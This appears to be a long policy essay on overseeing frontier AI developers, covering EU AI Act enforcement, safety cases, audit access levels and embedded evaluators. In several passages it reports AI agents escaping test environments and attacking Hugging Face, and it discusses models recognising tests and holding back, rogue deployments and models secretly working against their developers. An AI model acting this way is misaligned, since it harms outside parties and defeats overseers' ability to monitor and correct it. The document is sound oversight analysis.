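Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

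Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the information is insufficient or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk on a European scale. The office may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with the rules or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

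The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators more access than most outside testers could expect. This can include the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logs that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could see the tests and train its model to pass them.

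The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety. The Commission only has to find that the company appears to have broken the law. The NRC hesitated at Davis-Besse because it believed it needed direct proof of a leak, and this lower standard should make a similar delay less likely.

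Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's chapter on evaluations mentions a right to enter a company's premises. An evaluator can demand a connection to the servers, but the company provides it. This is enough for many questions about software, since she can test a filter as well remotely as on site. Remote access is less suited to finding what the company hasn't disclosed, such as a forgotten copy of a model or a contractor's open connection. A laboratory inspector, by contrast, can open the freezers and compare their contents with the inventory. The Commission may have gained other means in July, when amendments to the Act brought what Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls "stronger enforcement tools". It is unclear whether these include a right to enter the premises of companies that develop general-purpose models.

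### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

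On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission's formal powers are strong, but it learns of incidents slowly.

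There is no public record of an Article 92 evaluation, a restriction or a recall by early December. An open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to move from asking questions to conducting evaluations and, if necessary, imposing fines and ordering removal from the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about themselves.

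Information requests are a reasonable first step for an office whose powers are only months old, and an evaluation without good questions might achieve little. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Experts therefore doubt whether the Act covers these incidents, according to a Euronews report cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that it could apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the European market.

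Even if the official is right, withdrawal and recall would have done little against the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never put it on the market. Only OpenAI could have stopped the run in time. The Commission's powers are better suited to a dangerous product that remains on sale, because an investigation that takes weeks may still prevent most of the harm. They might also deter careless testing in the first place, if a company knew that it could delay its next release in Europe.

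### Federal powers in the United States

The companies involved are American, but no US federal agency has the kind of powers over AI models that the NRC has over reactors. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents and take a company to court. In September an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC could act if a company had misled customers about its safeguards, but it doesn't license models or set limits on their failure rates. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of sensitive technology, but that doesn't stop a company from running a dangerous model in the United States.

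The White House has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a form of self-policing. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor who found a serious fault would have no legal power under it to order a shutdown. Congress could create that power. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Until Congress acts, a federal official who wants to stop a dangerous training run will usually have to persuade the company, or find a law written for another purpose and convince a court that it applies.

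## Safety cases: requiring the developer to argue that the system is safe

If the law required a safety case, an AI company would have to persuade a regulator before starting a risky training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The reviewer of a safety case looks for flaws in the developer's own reasoning, whereas an inspector usually compares a plant with a standard that someone else wrote.

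When a safety case is required, uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous counts against the developer. If nobody knows, an inspector has no finding and so can't order anything, but a reviewer can refuse permission because the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

In one common format, the developer states a top claim and splits it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. The arguments are the reasons to think that the narrower claims, if true, establish the broader one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes requiring safety cases from developers of the most capable models and leaves out companies that build products on them, but the bank's refund assistant is a simpler example.

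Suppose the bank claims that fraud through the assistant can't cost it more than $10,000 a day. It supports this with three narrower claims. The assistant can pay out money only through the refund tool, the tool stops at $10,000 a day, and nobody can raise the limit without two managers' approval. Its evidence is a list of the assistant's permissions, a test in which engineers try to exceed the limit, and the access settings. The reviewer discovers that the assistant can also issue gift vouchers. The three narrower claims are still true, but the original claim is false, because vouchers also cost the bank money and the refund tool's limit doesn't cover them. Safety engineers call an objection like this a *defeater*, and a careful developer lists the defeaters it knows about and its answer to each.

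*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses two kinds of argument. *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, as the bank did, and works only if no part is missing. *Substitution* replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test. For example, a developer might argue that its model is bad at finding flaws in software because it failed a set of test problems. This works only if the problems resemble the real task. The developer has to state each of these conditions as a separate claim, called a side-claim.

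A safety case reveals when a precondition is missing. If the bank relied on the model to reject false stories, it would have to claim that its test stories resemble the ones fraudsters will invent next year. Nobody has good evidence for that, so the claim would be visibly unsupported. An inspector with a checklist might have ticked "model has passed fraud tests" without asking whether the tests resemble future fraud.

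But a safety case can't show a gap that nobody has thought of. If the bank forgets about vouchers, its safety case won't have a blank entry for them. The side-claim that the list is complete gives the reviewer a reason to look for omissions, but she still has to know enough about the system to find them.

### Safety cases in British nuclear regulation

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses each nuclear site on condition that the operator produces and maintains a safety case. The operator uses it to set the plant's operating limits, revises it before any significant change, and reviews it about every ten years. ONR's specialists concentrate on the parts of the case that matter most to safety, and ONR can refuse permission to start or restart a reactor. The operator also has to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so meeting a fixed minimum isn't enough if a cheap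 improvement is available.

The reactors at Hunterston B in Scotland show how a safety case works when knowledge is incomplete. Their cores were stacks of graphite bricks, which cracked with age and couldn't be replaced. If there were enough cracks, an earthquake might distort the core and stop the control rods from going in. The operator, EDF, wrote a safety case that allowed up to 350 cracks. In 2018, inspections of one reactor showed that cracks were forming faster than EDF had expected and that the core had probably passed the limit. The reactor stayed shut while EDF gathered evidence for a new case, which included computer models and tests that shook a scale model of a core. In August 2020, ONR let the reactor restart for a limited period.

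EDF never knew exactly how many cracks there were, because engineers could inspect only part of the core at a time. It had to show that its safety argument held despite this uncertainty, and the reactor stayed off until ONR agreed. The Davis-Besse reactor, by contrast, kept running while the NRC looked for proof that it was unsafe.

Safety cases may be harder to apply to AI, even inside a nuclear plant. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) suggests that traditional safety cases will struggle to provide the certainty that nuclear uses of AI require. The published attempts it cites concern hypothetical systems.

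### The argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute, wrote a template for arguing that a model can't do much to help with cyberattacks. In this kind of argument, called an *inability argument*, the developer argues that the model couldn't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. The template has four main steps.

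| Step | What the developer claims or shows | What has to be true for the step to work |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed | Someone has decided how much risk is acceptable |
| Risk model | It can't make a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical national infrastructure | The developer has found the easiest ways to do harm |
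| Proxy task | It can't bring the non-expert up to the apprentice's level on puzzles about finding and exploiting software flaws | The puzzles are good indicators of real skill |
| Evidence | Scores from the model alone, from the model with human oversight, and from people using it | The testers followed good practice and drew out the model's full ability |

A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. There are far too many combinations to test, so the developer looks for those that demand the least skill. Goemans and colleagues reason that if an AI model can't help with these, it is unlikely to be dangerous in the other combinations. This reasoning makes sense for people, who usually learn easy things before hard ones, but it is less reliable for AI models, which may fail at a simple task and succeed at one that experts find difficult. A developer could partly address this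 by also testing a few harder attacks.

The puzzles are mostly "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. The developer has to justify using them, perhaps by showing that people who do well on them also do well at real attacks.

All this covers only familiar kinds of attack. For new kinds, which nobody can test for in advance, the developer has to show that it will monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if a new danger appears, and respond effectively. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called it speculative whether AI would lead to new kinds of attack. The agents' joint attack on Hugging Face was arguably one. It had no human attacker, so a list of risk models that began with criminals and spies would not have included it. The template leaves loss of control to a separate safety case, which is reasonable,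 but someone then has to check for dangers that neither case covers.

### When the model can do it

As models improve, the claim about the proxy task fails first. Suppose an apprentice solves 30% of the puzzles, while a non-expert solves 10% with last year's model and 60% with this year's. The argument has the same structure, but the evidence now contradicts the claim. The developer could make a weaker claim, such as that the model doesn't help experts, but this only works until the next improvement. After July 2026, OpenAI could hardly have made an inability argument for the models that broke into Hugging Face.

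The evidence can also become unreliable before the scores look alarming, because a model may recognise the tests and hold back.

Goemans and colleagues name two alternatives. In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the model has the ability but claims that the safeguards around it prevent the harm. High-containment laboratories rely on the same argument, and an inspector can test much of it by attacking the barriers. In July, OpenAI in effect relied on a control argument when it trusted its test environments to contain the models. To write that argument out, its engineers would also have had to claim that the environments shared nothing an agent could take over, which was false.

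Control arguments also require a clear definition of where the system ends. Austin Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the parts the designer is responsible for, then argue that the system is safe under stated conditions, usually assuming that people use it as intended. An agent that can break into other companies' computers makes both steps harder. OpenAI's engineers, for example, would presumably have put Hugging Face outside the boundary.

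In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer claims that the model would consistently behave well even though it could do harm. This argument does not require a perfect barrier, but it is the hardest kind to support because it depends on how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested. As models become more capable, developers therefore move from claims about what a model can do, which evaluators can test fairly well, towards claims about what it will do.

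### Cases written to reach a foregone conclusion

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier, should have identified this danger.

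The Nimrod Review (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, is the best-known criticism of safety cases. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer, the Ministry of Defence, the impression that it had finished. Ministry staff did not read the reports carefully, and an independent adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the work without properly checking it.

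Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having them written largely by people who knew the aircraft. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" so that writers would look for danger instead of collecting reassurance. The Nimrod's safety case was still partly useful, because it recorded the hazards whose assessment was unfinished, and an attentive reader could have seen how many there were.

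An AI company with a release date also wants to conclude that its model is safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in 2026 and called for a change of culture as well as new rules. A regulator can't order a company to be curious about its own mistakes, but it could pay a second team to write the strongest case that the model is dangerous and require the developer to answer it.

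### How confident a reader should be

A top claim such as "the model poses no unacceptable risk" is either true or false, but the evidence for it is never conclusive. Suppose it depends on eight claims, all of which must be true, and a reader is 95% confident in each. If her doubts are independent, her confidence that all eight are true should be

0.95⁸ ≈ 66%.

If the doubts are related, the figure could be anywhere from 60% (if no two claims can be false together) to 95% (if one hidden problem would make all eight false at once). None of these figures accounts for a danger that the developer left out of the argument.

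Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in a cyber inability argument and found it difficult. They proposed having language models play a panel of experts who revise their estimates in rounds. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, but it doesn't ensure that they are accurate. In SaferAI's study of cyberattacks, the simulated experts' estimates sometimes differed widely from those of human experts.

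Barrett and colleagues found that trying to estimate confidence in a safety case can improve the case. Rough numbers are good enough to help a developer rank its doubts and investigate the most damaging ones first, but not to prove that a case has met a strict limit. Goemans and colleagues stated their top claim in words because a numerical limit would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve. But the word "unacceptable" in that claim leaves a company considerable room for interpretation.

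### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

On 28 September, days after suspending training of its most capable models, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier *reinforcement learning* run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that these documents would ideally be safety cases, but calls these an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

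The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would review training tasks for opportunities to cheat and track how often a model recognises a test, with set levels that block further progress. They would use partly trained versions of the model to attack the model's test environment and every service the model could reach. They would store records of agents' actions where nobody could alter them, and a severe alert would automatically pause the run. The guidelines don't cover deployment to customers or within the company.

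Before a run, staff would also have to write down how it might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve the run. The company would have to list the remaining risks and remain able to return to an earlier version of the model.

An inspector could check most of these measures, and several address failures from that summer. But they are mainly a list of good practices. A safety case must explain why the measures together make a run acceptably safe, and a company could follow the whole list without explaining this. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list but doesn't think completing it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, much as a nuclear regulator counts near misses.

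OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI does not seem to have published a complete safety case by early December.

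Part of an argument has appeared, though. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced work with four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, it will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
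2. Strong tests and attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims would fit well into a trustworthiness argument, and setting them out shows how they depend on each other. If the fourth claim is false, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence for the third, because the monitors might have missed an attempt. The second claim is also weaker if models can recognise tests. The argument's value also depends on what reviewers can see, and Brundage and colleagues think auditors cannot yet rule out serious deception by a company.

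### Whether companies will write convincing cases

In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that if very powerful AI arrived within a few years, AI companies were unlikely to produce *high-assurance* safety cases, meaning thorough, checkable arguments that their AI posed very little risk of an existential catastrophe. He doubted that companies could do the necessary work in time, or that they would stop on their own if they couldn't. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are some evidence that companies will stop on their own, but they lasted only weeks. The company's description of safety cases as an aspiration supports Greenblatt's doubt that the work would be done in time.

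Goemans and colleagues accept that some claims in their safety case template could prove false, but think that even imperfect cases make developers reason more carefully and reveal where critics disagree. Those benefits are a good reason to write safety cases, but a much weaker reason to let a company proceed because it has written one.

Alek Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes plans that would let a company deploy a model whenever auditors found its safety case convincing. He thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If applied strictly, the rule would therefore block every such model. But he expects commercial pressure and confusing arguments to lead auditors to approve these models anyway, and companies to continue dangerously with the auditors' approval.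 He also points out that someone could steal a company's methods even if the company never deployed the model.

As a stopgap, Westover suggests simpler limits, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. An inspector could check much of this from dates and usage records, without judging a safety argument. But the six-month limit would delay a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one.

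## What outside auditors of AI companies can see and conclude

Westover's six-month limit would be fairly easy to enforce because it concerns what a company does with a model, and companies keep records of what they do. An auditor can check a company's practices using logs, access lists, decision records and interviews with staff, without needing to understand how the model works internally.

### Checking the company instead of the model

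Take OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An auditor could draw 30 severe alerts at random from the past year's log and compare the time of each alert with the time of the response. If staff had been late for one alert in ten, the chance that her sample would contain no late response is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

She would therefore almost certainly catch them. The arithmetic is the same as for tests of a model, but it works better here because last year's alerts are a fixed list, and no attacker can add a new kind of alert afterwards. She still needs to know that the log is complete, so she could trigger a few alerts herself and see whether they appear in it.

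She could check other claims in similar ways.

| The company's claim | How an auditor could check it | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Only 40 employees can copy the model's parameters | Compare the access list with the server's records, and try to copy them from another account | Whether one of the 40 will steal them |
| The safety team approves every release | Compare release dates with signed approvals | Whether the approvals were sound |
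| The company reports every serious incident to the regulator | Compare its reports with its internal incident log, and ask engineers what is missing | Which incidents nobody noticed |
| Customers get the same version that the testers examined | Compare the hashes of the two files | How the model will behave |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also argues that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, identified perhaps by their yearly spending on research or computing, rather than to particular models or uses. Its main example of a model-based rule is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. The bill originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Critics objected that this threshold would include many ordinary models as computing became cheaper, so legislators added a minimum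 training cost of $100 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any such line to go out of date, because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. Rules about uses, on the other hand, burden the many businesses that adopt AI. Some dangers, such as the theft of research secrets or an insider sabotaging the company's safety systems, also don't come from any one model. Only five to ten American companies build the most advanced AI, so a regulator could get to know each of them well.

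A company can follow good procedures and still produce a dangerous model. Staff at Dugway seem to have followed their protocols when they shipped live anthrax. An AI company's release committee might likewise meet on time, read every test result and approve a dangerous model because the tests were too weak to reveal the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim otherwise. They would keep some requirements for models within a wider set of rules for the company, but they leave open what most of those rules should be.

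I think the objection limits what a good result means more than it limits the value of the audit.

A missing approval or an ignored alert is a fault regardless of what the model is like, and many of the failures behind the attack on Hugging Face were of this kind. A clean audit shows only that the company does what it says, which isn't enough to show that its model is safe.

### Kinds of access

What an auditor can conclude also depends on what the company lets her see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of access.

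With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and read its outputs, as a customer does. She has found a fault if the system gives a harmful answer, but she may not be able to tell whether the model or a filter caused it. If she gets no harmful answers, she has learned only about the prompts she tried.

*White-box* access lets an auditor examine and alter the model itself. She can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the chance of a refusal, and use this to find successful attacks much faster than by guessing. She can also train a copy further to see whether this brings back a dangerous ability that safety training had hidden. *Grey-box* access is anything between white-box and black-box access, such as seeing the probability the model gives to each possible next word.

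*Outside-the-box* access, as Casper and colleagues call it, covers the training data, the code, technical documents, the results of the company's own tests and conversations with staff. An auditor with this information can ask why the company ran one test and not another. The successful teams in Marks and colleagues' experiment combined this kind of access with white-box access.

Companies have some good reasons to refuse auditors full access. A leaked copy of a model's parameters could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and detailed notes on the model's weaknesses would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, as buyers do when they examine a firm before a merger. They also want secure test environments in which the auditor can't copy the model and the company can't see the tests. Anthropic and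 the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to show readers how thorough an audit was. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, by contrast, describe how dangerous a model is.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | An example of what she could conclude |
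|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells her | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the insides of important systems, decision records, past incidents and interviews across the company | That her samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving her | The company's own tests give the same results when she repeats them, and it followed its release rules |
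| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; records that reveal tampering, unannounced visits and several separate teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it had tried hard to cheat |

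They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even that is little for a company that spends billions on computing, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

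The harder problem at the top levels is proving that something doesn't exist. To rule out a secret training run, auditors have to account for the company's computing power. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, or 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its job records cover 70 million. Chips may have been idle or broken for the missing 2 million chip-hours, but that would also be enough time to run nearly 2,800 chips all month on an undisclosed project.

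Because the company also writes the job records, auditors at AAL-4 would want logs in which they can detect any alteration, and chips that let them verify what has been run. They would also take some chips apart to look for tampering. Engineers have yet to build and test most of this at the scale of a large data centre. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon. Those dates now look optimistic, because companies and auditors are still arguing about which employees the auditors may talk to.

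The levels also help prevent what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, a form of abstraction error in which readers take an audit of a company's best-behaved system as a verdict on the company. An accurate AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's main product could still have missed the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. These organisations would gain from a rule requiring more auditing. But the AALs also make it easier to see how little some existing audits can show, which doesn't obviously serve the auditors' interests. Ball and Ramakrishnan also contributed to the proposal, so their agreement that the company is the right thing to examine is not wholly independent support.

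### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose low risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could read the passages the public would not see and judge whether they mattered.

The next report was about whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of people who relied on it. Anthropic again shared the unredacted text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

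METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR (2026) published two reviews of this argument. The second, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make, but METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

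This shows that an outside reviewer can publicly reject a developer's argument and go on working with the developer. It doesn't show that the risk was high, since a badly supported conclusion can still be true. Unlike Britain's nuclear regulator, METR can't refuse anyone permission to operate and can only publish its opinion.

METR also tried examining companies directly. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

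METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to detect and shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that the warning was justified.

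The examination covered companies as well as models, and METR plans to repeat it. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but they could remove confidential details, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR is unusually frank about how these terms affected its work. It challenged redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

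By contrast, a nuclear plant's operator can't withdraw from inspection, and the NRC publishes a grade for each plant so that people can compare plants. A resident inspector is also there when something goes wrong, whereas METR's assessment covered four weeks in the spring.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in the last weeks before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses much of the danger. A company's staff may use a model long before customers do, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors the model. The model may also recognise the tests. Apollo therefore argues for *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company with the access of an employee.

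Anthropic promised this in September and named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Its staff can observe training, talk to employees and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

This is the closest any AI company has come to granting the access a resident inspector has. US federal rules entitle a resident inspector at a nuclear plant to the same immediate access as a regular employee, and forbid the operator from warning staff that the inspector is coming.

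The weakness is that Accenture is not fully independent of Anthropic, which chose the firm and pays it. Since December 2025 the two have also run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to other companies, so a harsh report could damage Accenture's own sales. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic accepts that standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and it is discussing trials with non-profits that would fund their own work.

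### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI signed up four organisations in November, each with a narrower task than that phrase implies.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess the four claims about secret misbehaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and separately test the company's monitors. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will study the insides of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. This makes Goodfire's task closer to consulting than to auditing.

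Apollo has published the most detailed terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo's staff may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

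An engineer at an AI company who has seen colleagues ignore an alert is someone an auditor would want to interview, but he is unlikely to come forward if his employer has to know first. At US nuclear plants, workers can speak to the resident inspector in confidence, and federal rules forbid the operator from punishing them for it.

The table compares the two embedded programmes with a resident inspector.

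| | Resident nuclear inspector | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | The NRC | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What she can see | The whole plant and its records | Training, development and deployment, with access like an employee's | Material relevant to four agreed claims |
| Whom she can talk to | Any worker | Anthropic's employees | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
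| Who controls publication | The NRC | Standards still unsettled | Apollo, after OpenAI has removed confidential details |
| What follows a serious finding | The NRC can order a correction or a shutdown | Anthropic decides | OpenAI decides |

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety employees. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

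OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can ask the company to confirm in writing what they learned informally. This answer is reasonable for a first trial, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needs to know which employees have approached an assessor.

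The written confirmations also give OpenAI some control over what the public learns. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can verify it independently. But Mowshowitz reports that Apollo may disclose a refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as essential to the agreement.

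The right to report that a company refused access is valuable because readers can treat the refusal as a warning sign. When a client withholds important evidence, financial auditors formally qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similarly unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

Apollo may soon need to use it. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

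Even with wider access, auditors can run short of time. METR and Redwood's investigators had six days on site after the Hugging Face attack, and there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents have significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt found the agents' work often left out key details or was overconfident. An auditor who visits an AI company for a week has to learn what is normal there while looking for anything abnormal, whereas a resident inspector at a nuclear plant has years to learn what is normal.

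### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Auditors who depend on the companies they audit may go easy on them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment that measured how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

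The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories over two years. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

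Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for a common air pollutant. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had invented or adjusted them. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most.

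This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires them. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the new system introduced several at once. The regulator could also catch dishonest auditors because a second technician could return to the same chimney and take a reading to compare with the first. AI auditors usually lack a comparable check. A second auditor of an AI safety case might honestly disagree with the first, and nobody could prove which was right. Random assignment would still help, but the checks on accuracy would be weaker.

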